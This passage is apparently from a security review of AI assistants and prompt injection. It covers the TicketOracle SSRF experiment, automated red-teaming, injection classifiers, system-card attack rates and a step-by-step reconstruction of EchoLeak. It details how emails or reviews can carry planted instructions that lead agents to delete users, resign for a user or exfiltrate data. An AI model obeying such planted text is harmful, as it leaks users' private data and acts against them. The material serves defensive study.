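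Two other companies traced incidents to Fireworks that month, although no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all of them. David describes how an attacker used Fireworks's valid credentials to read drivers' licence data from a cloud environment that Uber had built for the supplier, without triggering Uber's alerts. At Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, someone used a key that the company had issued to Fireworks to open logs of the assistant's work. The logs contained unredacted credentials, which the thief used to serve a tampered extension from Cursor's marketplace for about 11 hours. The Cursor incident suggests that reviewers should treat logs as a likely place to find secrets.

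Suppliers that don't work with the model can also create security risks. In *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), OpenAI told customers about an intrusion at Mixpanel, which provided web analytics for OpenAI's developer site. The incident affected users of that site and a limited number of ChatGPT users who had submitted help-centre tickets.

### A shared chat that could take over an account

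In October 2026, researchers at the security company Parameter found that they could take over a ChatGPT account just by getting its signed-in owner to open a link to a shared chat. Writing for the company in *Do the Math*, Goyal (2026) explains that the attacker's script could then list the owner's conversations, read private ones, send them to an outside server, and act on the site as the owner.

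The attack began with the HTML preview, a feature that turns web code in a chat into a small working page. Anyone could have written that code, so ChatGPT runs it in a sandbox, a frame that the browser treats as a separate website. The sandbox kept the code from reading the main page, but the main page also used MathLive, an open-source library for entering formulas. *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts* (Willison, 2026) explains that part of this library accepted messages from any frame and inserted their contents into the main page as web code. The preview could therefore make the library create a new frame outside the sandbox.

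As a further defence, ChatGPT restricted the sites from which the browser could load scripts. However, one approved site could be made to return an attacker's script in its reply, so the browser accepted the script. No step in the attack relied on manipulating the model.

InternetUA's *ChatGPT міг злити приватні чати через одне посилання* (2026) dates the report to 18 October, OpenAI's confirmation to 21 October and the complete fix to 26 October. Parameter tested the attack only on its own accounts, so the case demonstrates a vulnerability, not a breach. Several controls could have stopped the attack. The library could have checked which frame was sending the message, or displayed the contents as plain text. OpenAI could have kept the formula keyboard in its own sandbox, or approved fewer outside sites for scripts.

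A review can miss a flaw like this when different people check each part. The preview's sandbox worked as designed, and the formula library probably seemed like a minor addition. The danger came from the messages between them, which a threat model should show as data crossing a trust boundary.

Sharing and preview features caused other problems that autumn. IBTimes UK's *Meta's Muse AI Under Fire After Researchers Uncover 6,800 Share Links* (2026) describes how researchers found the links in public internet address records. Meta then paused the feature. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (November 2026) describes a preview flaw, since patched, that bypassed ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode.

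### Old flaws reached through the model

The model was mostly uninvolved in the five incidents above, but a model can also carry an attack to a flaw elsewhere in the product. Browsers, databases and command shells all act on text, and programmers have learned not to pass them text from strangers without checking it. When a model writes the text, programmers can forget that a stranger may have influenced it.

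In *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) describe eight classic web vulnerabilities that attackers might reach in this way. They conclude that "the LLM usually does not create the underlying vulnerability itself". Five of the eight have documented cases, and the other three are scenarios they constructed by analogy.

The browser case resembles the mail assistant's, where the threat was a script in a draft. In 2024 a researcher showed that someone could hide web code in an encoded string, ask the DeepSeek chatbot to decode it, and have the chat page run the result. The script could read the data that kept the user logged in. The decoding itself was harmless, and the fault was in the chat page, which ran the chatbot's answer as code.

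Databases are harder to protect. Some chatbots answer a question such as "which jobs are open in Athens?" by writing a database query. Researchers found that a user could get the whole table of users from such a chatbot by asking for it in plain English, because the chatbot's database account had permission to read everything. Parameterised queries don't prevent this, because the model writes the command itself. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend a read-only database account, a list of permitted tables, and a program that analyses each query's structure before the database runs it.

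In the shell case, the model fills in part of an operating-system command. The researchers cite a connector between coding assistants and Amazon's cloud service that would run an extra command if someone appended it to a legitimate one. The connector usually ran on a developer's own machine, where an outsider couldn't reach it directly, but an attacker could hide an instruction in a shared code repository and wait for the developer's assistant to read it. In 2025, the Drupal project, which maintains a widely used system for running websites, issued an advisory for the same class of flaw, operating-system command injection, in its AI module.

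In another documented case, a shop's chatbot looked up orders by number without checking who was asking. The numbers followed a predictable pattern, so an outsider could guess them and collect other customers' email addresses and delivery details. An ordinary order page with the same missing check would have leaked the same data. The chatbot made the data easier to collect because it could answer about several orders at once.

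One of the constructed scenarios shows how an old flaw can have a delayed effect. In cross-site request forgery, a malicious page causes a visitor's browser to send a request to another site where the visitor is logged in. If that site is an AI assistant with long-term memory, the forged request could save a false fact, such as a supplier's new bank details. The attack would have no visible effect until the user asked about a payment, perhaps weeks later. The assistant's maker can prevent it by checking that requests to change the memory come from its own site, as web developers have done for years with account settings.

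### An experiment with seven models

To measure one of these routes, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built TicketOracle, a test website with a chatbot that answers questions about concerts. They chose server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send requests that the attacker couldn't send directly. The flaw in Microsoft's video service was of the same class.

The chatbot had a single tool, which fetched any web address the model supplied. The same machine ran an administrative service that could list and delete users. The service required no password because it accepted requests only from that machine. An outside attacker couldn't reach the service directly, but the chatbot's tool could because it ran on the same machine.

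The researchers tried four direct attacks by typing instructions into the chat. One tested whether a particular internal service was running, another requested the list of users, and two made changes such as deleting a user. The service returned a confirmation for one of the deletion attacks and nothing for the other. They also tried an indirect attack by planting an instruction in a concert review, which the chatbot read when an innocent user asked what people thought of the concert.

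They ran each attack ten times on each of seven models in April 2026. They tried the planted review with a plain system prompt and with a hardened one, which listed the permitted addresses and told the model to refuse all others. The numbers are successes out of ten.

| Model | Detect a service | List users | Delete, with confirmation | Delete, empty reply | Planted review, plain prompt | Planted review, hardened prompt |
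|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the plain prompt, 143 of the 280 direct attempts succeeded, about 51%. The hardened prompt stopped every direct attack on every model, but the planted review still succeeded against Llama in all ten attempts.

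Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian place the vulnerability in the application and treat the model as something that changes the odds of exploiting it. Two models in this table resisted every attack while the application stayed the same, which could suggest that the model is the main risk, but the pattern of refusals supports their view. GPT-oss and Gemini carried out the deletion every time when the service confirmed it and never when the reply was empty, although the two attacks could do the same damage. A developer could hardly predict that behaviour, let alone build a security rule on it.

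The zeros also deserve some caution because the researchers ran the ten attempts one after another in a single conversation, so a model that had refused once could see its own refusal the next time. Claude's refusals grew shorter until they were almost single words. Ten attempts in fresh conversations would have provided better evidence, but zero successes would still have been compatible with a true success rate as high as about 26%. The researchers also didn't try to refine their attacks against the models that resisted.

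Successful attacks on Llama rose from six to ten with the hardened prompt. The researchers say the hardening amplified the attack. But they also changed the attack by adding a fake notice to the planted review, saying that the list of permitted addresses had changed, and this could explain the rise instead. The safer conclusion is that the written rules failed to protect Llama from this particular notice.

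The repairs the researchers rank highest don't involve the model. The chatbot could supply only the name of a concert, and ordinary code could build the address from an approved list. The code could also refuse any address on the internal network, and the administrative service could require a password. With the first repair, fooling the model could at most produce a request for information about the wrong concert.

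### The controls that reviewers look for

Most of the controls that follow from these cases would appear in a review of any web service. The mail assistant from the start of the review needs all of them.

| Control | In the mail assistant | A test before release |
|---|---|---|
| Per-user authorisation outside the model | The file search runs with the manager's own permissions, and ordinary code enforces them | Ask for a file that the manager can't open, and call the search directly without the model |
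| Tenant isolation, which keeps each customer's data and running code apart | Caches, indexes and containers carry the customer's identity, and the server checks it on every read | Place a unique phrase in one customer's files and search for it from another's account under heavy load |
| Output encoding, which makes a browser display text without running it | Drafts appear as plain text or a short list of safe formats | Have the model return script, links and images, and see what the page does with them |
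| Secret handling | Keys stay in the server's key store, never in prompts or logs, and each key opens one thing | Search prompts, logs and code for keys, and time how long it takes to replace one |
| Short log retention | The maker deletes full prompts and drafts after a few days | Look for a test message in every store, including backups, after the deadline |
| Dependency checks | The maker lists every outside library with its version and what it can reach | Compare the list with known vulnerabilities, and send each library unexpected input |
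| Supplier checks | The maker knows what each supplier receives, how long it keeps it, and what its keys open | Ask for evidence of deletion, and rehearse cutting the supplier off |

Authorisation has to be enforced outside the model because a rule in the system prompt works only when the model follows it, and in TicketOracle, Llama did not follow the rule.

Secrets need particular care in these products because people paste them into chats and agents copy them into logs. They are also easy to sell. Greig describes a trade in stolen access to models, called LLMjacking by incident responders at Google, that left some victims with more than $100,000 in charges in a day. A spending limit on each key caps that loss. Keys in prompts can also leak from suppliers. *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) summarises a study by the security company Dragos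 in which strangers used credentials that the researchers had planted in prompts.

Retention is harder to check because a customer can't see inside a supplier's systems. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) defines zero data retention as keeping neither prompts nor responses after processing a request. Eligible API customers can get this, but a reviewer still has to ask which features it covers. KIberblick notes that Notion's own zero-retention promise to large customers applied to requests to model providers but not to features such as chat history and Insights, which need stored data. A customer who read only the promise could have believed that no chats were stored anywhere. Deleting everything can also make misuse harder to detect. OpenAI acknowledges that some serious misuse may become visible only across several interactions, so it is developing a way to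 look for such patterns that remains compatible with zero retention.

David recommends restricting each supplier's key to the data and networks that supplier needs, sending suppliers as little data as possible, and practising cutting them off quickly. Uber severed its data connections on 9 October, the day it learned of the breach, but the attacker had read the drivers' data two days earlier. A fast cut-off can only limit losses after a breach is discovered, so the restrictions on the key determine how much a thief can take before then.

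### Misuse of access the model legitimately has

Critics of the view can accept every control in the table and still object that these controls don't stop the email with the hidden instruction. The file search returns the negotiating memo because the manager is allowed to open it. The draft is plain text with no script, no other customer's data is involved, no key has leaked, and the maker deletes its logs on time. The attacker gets the company's highest acceptable price even though each ordinary control has worked.

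Defenders of the software-first view can answer that per-user authorisation at least kept the loss small. The attacker gets what one manager can see, while the open bucket at 302.ai exposed the files of an entire service. Defenders can also argue that misuse of legitimate access is an old problem. An employee can abuse a valid account, and a thief can use a stolen key, as happened at Uber. Security teams already respond by limiting what each account can do, requiring approval for risky actions and watching for unusual behaviour. NCC Group's recommendation to show WhatsApp's summaries as plain text was a measure of this kind.

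The first part of the answer is convincing when each user has access to little data. It is much weaker for a chief executive's assistant, because the chief executive's permissions may cover most of what the company wants to protect. The second part is right about the remedies, but a reviewer who checks only for the usual flaws would have no reason to recommend them here. The mail assistant's file search and its function for saving drafts both look correct in a code review. The combination looks dangerous only to a reviewer who knows that a stranger's email can steer the model.

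The comparison with stolen credentials also has a limit. Uber could cut off Fireworks's access once it knew about the theft. The maker of the mail assistant can delete a malicious email, but the assistant will keep reading strangers' emails with the same access to the manager's files.

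## The view that the model can be hardened and its resistance measured

Model developers train the model to ignore instructions like the one hidden in the email, though none of them promises that it always will. They argue that training and filtering make most injections fail, that tests can measure how many still succeed, and that each release that lowers this number makes users safer.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) makes this case for Atlas, a web browser with an agent mode in which the model reads pages, clicks and types for the user. OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams and thinks neither is likely ever to be fully solved. It wants users to be able to trust the agent as they would a competent, security-aware colleague. Such a colleague can still fall for a good scam, but rarely enough that people give them access to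 company email.

### Training the model to rank its instructions

A product labels each piece of text it sends to the model with its source, such as the maker's system prompt, the user, or a tool that fetched outside content. Developers train the model to give these sources different authority, an ordering that OpenAI calls the instruction hierarchy. The system prompt ranks first, the user second, and emails, web pages and search results last. The model should use those last sources as information without following any instructions they contain.

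For a model that will run the mail assistant, the training could go like this:

1. The trainers write a conversation in which two sources conflict. The manager asks for a reply to the supplier, and the supplier's email contains a line telling the assistant to look up the highest acceptable price.
2. As the correct answer, they take the reply that the model would have written if the line had not been there.
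3. They adjust the model's weights to make that answer more likely, and repeat this over many thousands of conversations.
4. They mix in conversations where the model should do what the outside text asks. If the supplier's email asks for the order number in the reply, the manager would want the assistant to include it.

The fourth step keeps the model useful, but it also shows why the ranking can't be a simple rule. A manager may write "just send him whatever he needs", which gives the supplier some of her authority, and the model has to judge how much. The labels are also just tokens in the prompt, so nothing forces the model to follow them.

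### Training on attacks that another model finds

Handwritten attacks soon stop being informative because a model can learn to resist their particular phrasings, so developers build automated attackers. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* argues that weak attacks reveal little about how susceptible a system is. In one of Google's methods, Actor Critic, an attacking model suggests injections, the target system returns a score for how close each came to working, and the attacker uses the score to improve the next suggestion. Google then tests the finished injection on many conversations the attacker hasn't seen, so the injection has to extract whatever private information each one contains.

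The attacker OpenAI uses to test Atlas is a language model trained by reinforcement learning and rewarded when an attack works. It drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the browser agent on the draft and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker revises the draft and retries it several times before committing to a final version. This gives it an advantage over outside attackers, who can't see the agent's full reasoning.

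The attacker found one attack in which a malicious email told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email while working on the request and resigned on the user's behalf instead. OpenAI reports that the attacker also found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports, including some that led the agent through dozens of steps.

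The company then trains new versions of the agent on the attacks that currently succeed, a method called adversarial training. It releases the improved agent to users and runs the attacker against it again. Some attacks also lead to changes outside the model, for example in monitoring.

Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes similar work, using scenarios in which an attacker tries to exfiltrate data. The company fine-tuned Gemini on a large set of realistic scenarios containing injections from its automated attacker, training the model to ignore the injections and carry out the user's original request. It says the fine-tuning did not significantly affect Gemini's performance on normal tasks.

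Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) generates many candidate injections, discards those that fail and develops the promising ones, without any knowledge of how the model works inside. SecurityWeek reports that in an email scenario TAP succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and still succeeded 53.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5. The two models differ in more than their security training, so that training may not account for the whole drop.

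Google DeepMind also tried simpler defences from the research literature. According to SecurityBrief US, these greatly reduced the success of basic attacks but did less well against adaptive ones. A reviewer who sees a large improvement in a developer's report should therefore ask which kind of attack was used to measure it.

### Classifiers around the model

Developers also put classifiers around the model. These are programs, often small models, that sort text into suspicious and ordinary. They can scan what the user types, what a tool returns, or what the model is about to show.

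The second of these matters most for indirect injection. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs what it calls prompt injection probes in many of its products. The probes inspect each tool result before the model acts on it and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction. Google protects Gemini with content classifiers and security reminders to the model. It also removes suspicious web addresses from the model's output, which would help against the kind of link that NCC Group worried about in WhatsApp's summaries.

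The quality of the classifier makes a large difference. In late 2025 Anthropic tested its browser extension with an attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each environment. Without safeguards, 8.0% of the attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. The extension's original safeguards reduced this only to 7.6%, while a new set reduced it to 1.4%. For the older Claude Sonnet 4, the corresponding rates were 13.8%, 10.7% and 2.0%, so it was much safer with the new safeguards than Opus 4.5 was without them.

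A classifier that flagged every odd-looking page would catch nearly all attacks, so testers also need to measure false alarms. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a successor to a benchmark from the search company Perplexity, therefore pairs each attacked page with a harmless version of the same page. It also provides the different views that a browser agent may receive, such as the page's code or a screenshot. White text on a white background appears in the code but not in the screenshot, so a classifier may do well on one view and badly on the other. The benchmark dates each injection by when a working product detected it, so testers can check whether a classifier built on older attacks recognises newer ones. Another part of the benchmark revises the attacks in response to feedback.

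### Checking what the model is about to do

The last layer checks the model's actions. When the model proposes a tool call, the product holds it while a classifier checks whether it looks dangerous. The classifier can also compare the call with the user's request. If the manager asked for a summary of her inbox and the model tries to forward a month of messages to an unknown address, the classifier should block the call. Anthropic's version, called auto mode, combines such a classifier with the probes, so an attack has to get past checks on both incoming text and outgoing actions.

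An action classifier is less effective when the harmful action resembles the task. When the mail assistant leaks the negotiating price in a draft, the file search and the saved draft both fit the manager's request. The classifier could catch the leak only if it also analyzed the draft's text and could identify the price as confidential.

### What the developers publish

Developers report their injection tests in system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a new model. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic. Several of its tests use attacks or software from Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September 2026, gives these results:

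| Test | Does the attacker adapt? | Attempts | Without injection safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, 37 scenarios | No, it uses a fixed set of 1,804 attacks | 1, 10 or 15 | 0.1%, 0.7% or 1.0% chance of at least one success | Not reported |
| Coding, 40 scenarios | To the scenarios, by practising on earlier Claude models | 200 per scenario | 9.26% of attempts, 31 scenarios | 2.05% of attempts, 18 scenarios |
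| Coding, with a stronger attacker | To the same scenarios, with longer and more varied training | 200 per scenario | 56.87% of attempts, 38 scenarios | 12.80% of attempts, 36 scenarios |
| Operating a computer by screen and mouse, 14 scenarios | To the scenarios | 200 per scenario | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios |
| Browser, 110 scenarios | No, it reuses attacks developed against Claude Opus 4.7 | 10 per scenario | 2.64% of attempts, 10 scenarios | No successes |

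The safeguards are the probes in the coding and computer tests, and auto mode in the browser test.

The two coding rows differ only in the attacker. The gap was even wider for Claude Opus 5, where the old attacker succeeded in 2.68% of attempts and the new one in 90.93%. The lower figure mostly reflected the old attacker's weakness. Anthropic describes the new test as highly permissive, since Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same scenarios it then attacked, but will use it as its main coding test from now on. That seems the right choice, though it will make the company's results look worse.

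In the browser row, no attack got through auto mode in 1,100 attempts. This is good evidence that the safeguards stop this particular collection of attacks, but an attacker who had practised against auto mode itself might do better. OpenAI's caution about the alignment tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also applies here: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

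The figures also show that the effects of the protective layers don't simply multiply, because the share of attacks the probes catch depends on the model. Against the stronger coding attacker, the probes cut the attack success rate by about four-fifths for Opus 5, from 90.93% to 18.21%, but by only a fifth for Claude Sonnet 5, from 19.47% to 15.76%. A plausible reason is that attacks subtle enough to fool Sonnet 5 also tend to fool the probes. Anthropic claims independence for a different pair, the probes and the action classifier, and these figures don't test that claim. A reviewer should still want each combination measured.

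### How one safeguard weakened another

An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered many of the coding requests sent to Fable 5.1. Anthropic runs a separate classifier that screens for requests to misuse the model for hacking, and Opus 4.8 answers the requests it flags. Coding scenarios often trigger the classifier. With the older attacker, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests that received a valid response, so the 9.26% in the table mostly measures Opus 4.8. With the stronger attacker, every successful attack was against Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests directly, and none of those attacks worked.

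The misuse classifier filtered requests before they reached Fable 5.1, and those it diverted may have included the best attacks, so the results don't establish that the model itself is close to immune. Users get the whole system, including the fallback, and a team that tested only the new model would have missed the weakness. Anthropic says it is working on how the classifiers interact. On the Gray Swan benchmark, the fallback made no noticeable difference.

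### The trend from one generation to the next

Anthropic's July 2026 card for Opus 5 gives the most direct comparison between generations, because the company ran the same tests on the preceding Opus model. The figures are for models with extended thinking switched on and, except in the first row, are shares of all attempts.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, at least one success in 15 attempts | 5.5% | 2.0% |
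| Coding, model alone | 7.03% | 0.56% |
| Coding, with probes | 2.09% | 0.18% |
| Computer use, model alone | 7.14% | 0.54% |
| Computer use, with probes | 5.11% | 0.25% |
| Browser, model alone | 31.5% | 3.70% |
| Browser, with auto mode | 0.08% | 0% |

Every row improved, most by a factor of eight or more. This is the best support for the developers' view, since a drop that large on four kinds of task is hard to attribute to luck. Some of the drop may come from the test itself, because the coding attacker had practised on earlier models and could have been less effective against a new one.

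The results also change when the model stays the same. When Anthropic repeated the coding test for its September card with the fallback in place, the rate for Opus 5 was 2.68%, nearly five times the July figure. The fallback model, Opus 4.8, had answered more than half of the requests. On the Gray Swan benchmark, which had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks in the meantime, the chance of a success in 15 attempts rose from 2.0% to 4.8%. Gray Swan also found that some runs labelled "without thinking" had used thinking, and the September card corrects them.

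A more capable model isn't necessarily more resistant to attack. In the July browser test, attackers succeeded in 29.7% of attempts against Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models at the time, and in 0.93% of attempts against Sonnet 5. A product team that upgrades from Sonnet 5 to Mythos 5 for better answers could make its product far easier to attack.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test, but refused malicious requests from users at the lowest rate of the models compared. Resisting instructions hidden in an email and refusing a malicious user are separate skills, and training can improve one without the other. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports progress for Claude Haiku 5.5 too. Developers build such cheap, fast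 models for repetitive work, which is likely to include sorting a company's incoming mail. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November 2026, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so even the September table describes a model that the company has replaced.

### Why the companies' figures don't line up

OpenAI measures resistance with its own tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that the company attacked the three versions of GPT-5.6 with GPT-Red, an attacking model it had trained through self-play, in which a model improves by competing against an opponent that is also learning. In an update of 3 August 2026, direct attacks succeeded against Sol, the largest version, about 0.05% of the time. In OpenAI's tests of indirect attacks, the average success rate was 3.77% against Sol, 3.32% against Terra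 and 2.94% against Luna.

Luna does best there and Sol worst. The order is reversed on the Gray Swan benchmark in Anthropic's July card, where attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against Sol, 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna. A buyer choosing among the three on resistance alone would pick a different model depending on which document they read.

The two tests use different attacks and tasks, and they measure success differently. OpenAI averages over attempts, while the Gray Swan figure is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. The Gray Swan rate for a single attempt against Sol is 3.1%, close to OpenAI's 3.77%, but the agreement is probably a coincidence, given the results for the other two versions.

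Even a shared benchmark doesn't make the comparison between models fair. Gray Swan collected its attacks in public competitions where people targeted particular models, and those models tend to do worse because the attacks were developed against them. Anthropic therefore warns against comparing Gemini 3.1 Pro with the others, and its September card leaves out models that the contestants had targeted. Of the remaining models, the most resistant from another company was Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, with an attack success rate of 9.2% within 15 attempts, compared with 1.0% for Fable 5.1. Gray Swan tested the rival models through their public services, which may include extra safeguards, and tested Claude without its injection-specific safeguards. If anything, that should favour the rivals. But Anthropic also helped to build the benchmark and decided which results to publish, so a reviewer would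 do better to test the candidate models on the product's own tasks.

A reviewer also has to check which safeguards come with the model. Anthropic describes the probes and auto mode as features of its own products, such as Claude Code and Claude Cowork. A company building a mail assistant on the model should ask whether it gets them too, because if it doesn't, the figures "without safeguards" apply.

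### What each layer costs

Suppose the mail assistant reads 100,000 emails a day and ten contain an injection. A classifier that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will raise about 1,000 false alarms a day and nine correct ones. If the product blocks every flagged email, about 1,000 legitimate messages go unanswered. If it shows a warning instead, users will soon click past it. The classifier is also likely to err on the emails that people most need, such as a message full of instructions from the IT department.

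Checks also take time. The model can't start reading a tool result until the probe has finished, and the tool can't run until the action classifier has approved the call. In a task with 30 tool calls, two checks per call, each taking a third of a second, would add 20 seconds. Users may accept that delay for an hour of coding work but not for a two-line reply. If an outside company runs the classifier, one more supplier also has access to the mail.

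Less obviously, training a model to distrust instructions in emails may make it ignore reasonable ones, such as a supplier's request for an order number. Google DeepMind's assurance about normal tasks is encouraging, but a maker should check it on tasks where the assistant ought to act on something in the outside text.

Anthropic's misuse classifiers are the clearest example of refused or downgraded work. On the Gray Swan benchmark, about half of Fable 5.1's coding runs fell back to the older model, so a customer who pays for the newest model may not get its answers. These classifiers are meant to detect hacking and biological weapons, not injected text, but they involve the same trade-off. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic chose a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks while it works to reduce false alarms.

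### The persistent attacker

*Building Browser Agents* (2025) objects that detection makes attacks less likely to succeed but does not eliminate any class of attack, and that even a minimal failure rate is unacceptable for an agent with access to email or banking. It cites a demonstration by the browser company Brave against Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. When a user asked Comet to summarise a page, hidden instructions could make it fetch one-time passwords from the user's email.

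An attacker's chances also grow with each attempt. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan test in which a strong attack succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. VentureBeat gives success rates of 17.8% on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th against the later Opus 4.6 when it operated a computer by screen. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%. The same model resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment, so the type of task matters as much as the number of attempts.

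Developers concede much of this. Anthropic wrote that a 1% success rate for attacks on its browser extension "still represents meaningful risk". Nolan (2025) notes in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* that OpenAI's admission has raised doubts about whether agents can ever work safely across the open web.

They do dispute that the laboratory attacker resembles a real one. Anthropic points out that criminals usually don't know the details of the system they attack, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. This argument is reasonable for a company's private system but weaker for a mail assistant on general sale, because an attacker can buy a subscription, fill a mailbox with invented memos and practise until an email works. The real target then receives only one message. Anthropic itself observes that the same email, sent to a thousand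 inboxes, compromises every agent that summarises it.

OpenAI and Google's better reply is that they don't rely on the model alone. OpenAI hopes to keep making attacks harder, and Google keeps searching for new attacks on its office software and updating its defences. Both also limit their products. Google asks the user to confirm certain actions. Fortune (2025) describes a logged-out mode in Atlas, in which the agent works without the user's accounts, and Watch Mode, which helps the user monitor the agent on sensitive sites. Atlas is also designed to ask before it sends an email or completes a purchase, and OpenAI advises users to give narrow instructions instead of telling the agent to take "whatever action is needed".

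These limits would stop some attacks that succeed against the model. For example, a user who reads the confirmation request carefully won't send a resignation letter by mistake. The limits help least where the product needs the access that the attacker wants. Logged-out mode suits an agent that compares flight prices, but an assistant that answers the manager's mail has to be logged in to her mailbox.

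## The view that the model will be fooled and the damage must be contained

Other practitioners accept that the assistant has to stay logged in and expect that an email will eventually fool its model, so they focus on limiting the damage. Steve Wilson and Rock Lambros, whom Cyber Security News names as leaders of the project behind the 2026 OWASP list, advise developers to stop trying to build a model that nobody can fool. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) quotes their alternative, which is to build the surrounding system so that "nothing important breaks" when an attack succeeds.

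The argument starts from David C's point that training and filters only lower an attacker's odds of success. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, says that filter vendors often claim to catch 95% of attacks. He considers that a failing grade in web security because attackers will look for the other 5%.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) turns this view into a rule for designers. Once a model has read untrusted text, the system must make it impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action. The rule also covers the model's output, since a link in an answer can leak data.

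OpenAI trains its models to resist injection but gives business customers similar advice. *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) asks them to work out the most serious thing an agent can complete before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. A mail assistant that can only save drafts could at worst put a confidential price in a draft, while one that can also send mail could email that price to an attacker. OpenAI adds that requiring approval to send doesn't undo the agent's reading of sensitive records or block other ways they could leak.

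### How EchoLeak turned an email into a leak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant inside Microsoft's office programs that can read any email or file its user can open. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found that an outsider could steal some of this data by sending the user one email. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack, which worked like this:

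1. The attacker sends an employee an email that reads like a normal business request to a person. Microsoft had a classifier to catch injections, but the polite wording got past it. The email also asks the reader not to mention it, so Copilot's answer won't reveal where the instructions came from.
2. The employee later asks Copilot about something at work. Copilot searches her mail and files, and puts the attacker's email into the prompt along with internal documents.
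3. The model follows the email's instructions and writes sensitive details into a web address in its answer. Copilot removed outside links from answers, but its filter recognised only one of the two ways to write a link in Markdown, a simple formatting language. The attacker used the other.
4. The address is for an image, so the employee's program requests it as soon as it displays the answer. The request carries the details with it, and she doesn't have to click anything.
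5. The program loads images only from approved domains. One of these domains hosted a Microsoft Teams preview service that would fetch any address someone gave it, so the attacker sent the request through Teams.

The employee would have noticed nothing worse than what looked like a broken image.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, published an advisory on 11 June, and reported no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. So EchoLeak was a demonstrated vulnerability, not a breach. Reddy and Gujral's description of it as the first known case of a prompt injection causing concrete data theft in a production system seems too strong, because Willison lists more than a dozen reports of the same kind of attack on widely used products, going back to ChatGPT in April 2023. EchoLeak was still unusually dangerous because the user didn't have to click anything.

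Any one of several controls would have broken the chain, even with a model that obeyed every word of the email.

| Point in the chain | Control that would break it | What the control costs |
|---|---|---|
| The outside email enters the search results | Leave outside mail out of any search that also covers internal files | Copilot overlooks relevant messages from customers and suppliers |
| The model reads the email beside private documents | Have a separate model, with no files or tools, process outside mail | More model calls, and answers that combine sources less easily |
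| The answer contains an outside address | Remove every outside address, however the model writes it, or show plain text | Users lose links they want |
| The program fetches the image | Never load images in answers automatically | Answers have no pictures from the web |
| Teams passes the request on | Approve only services that can't forward a request elsewhere | Someone has to examine each approved service |

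Reddy and Gujral also suggest tagging outside text so that the model treats it as data, which is a form of hardening. They report that Microsoft's changes included stripping images and the overlooked kind of link from outside content, and adding options to keep Copilot from using outside messages in certain contexts.

In August 2026 Microsoft fixed another set of flaws in the Copilot family, which the security company Varonis had reported in December 2025 under the name CoSnitch. According to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*, a victim who clicked a crafted link would start a prompt the attacker chose. The prompt could send out what the victim had told Copilot, as well as mail, files and calendar entries if the victim had connected those apps. When Copilot summarised a malicious web page, the page could also plant instructions in Copilot's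 long-term memory, and changing the password would not remove them. Varonis found no sign of abuse. Requiring the user to press a button before a prompt from a link runs would probably have stopped the link attack, but stopping the memory attack requires a check on what outside text can save to memory.

### Taking away one of three capabilities

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, collect the data and send it off. If any one is missing, the theft fails. Willison usually recommends removing the outside communication, because that takes the least away from users, and he says this is how vendors have mostly repaired their products.

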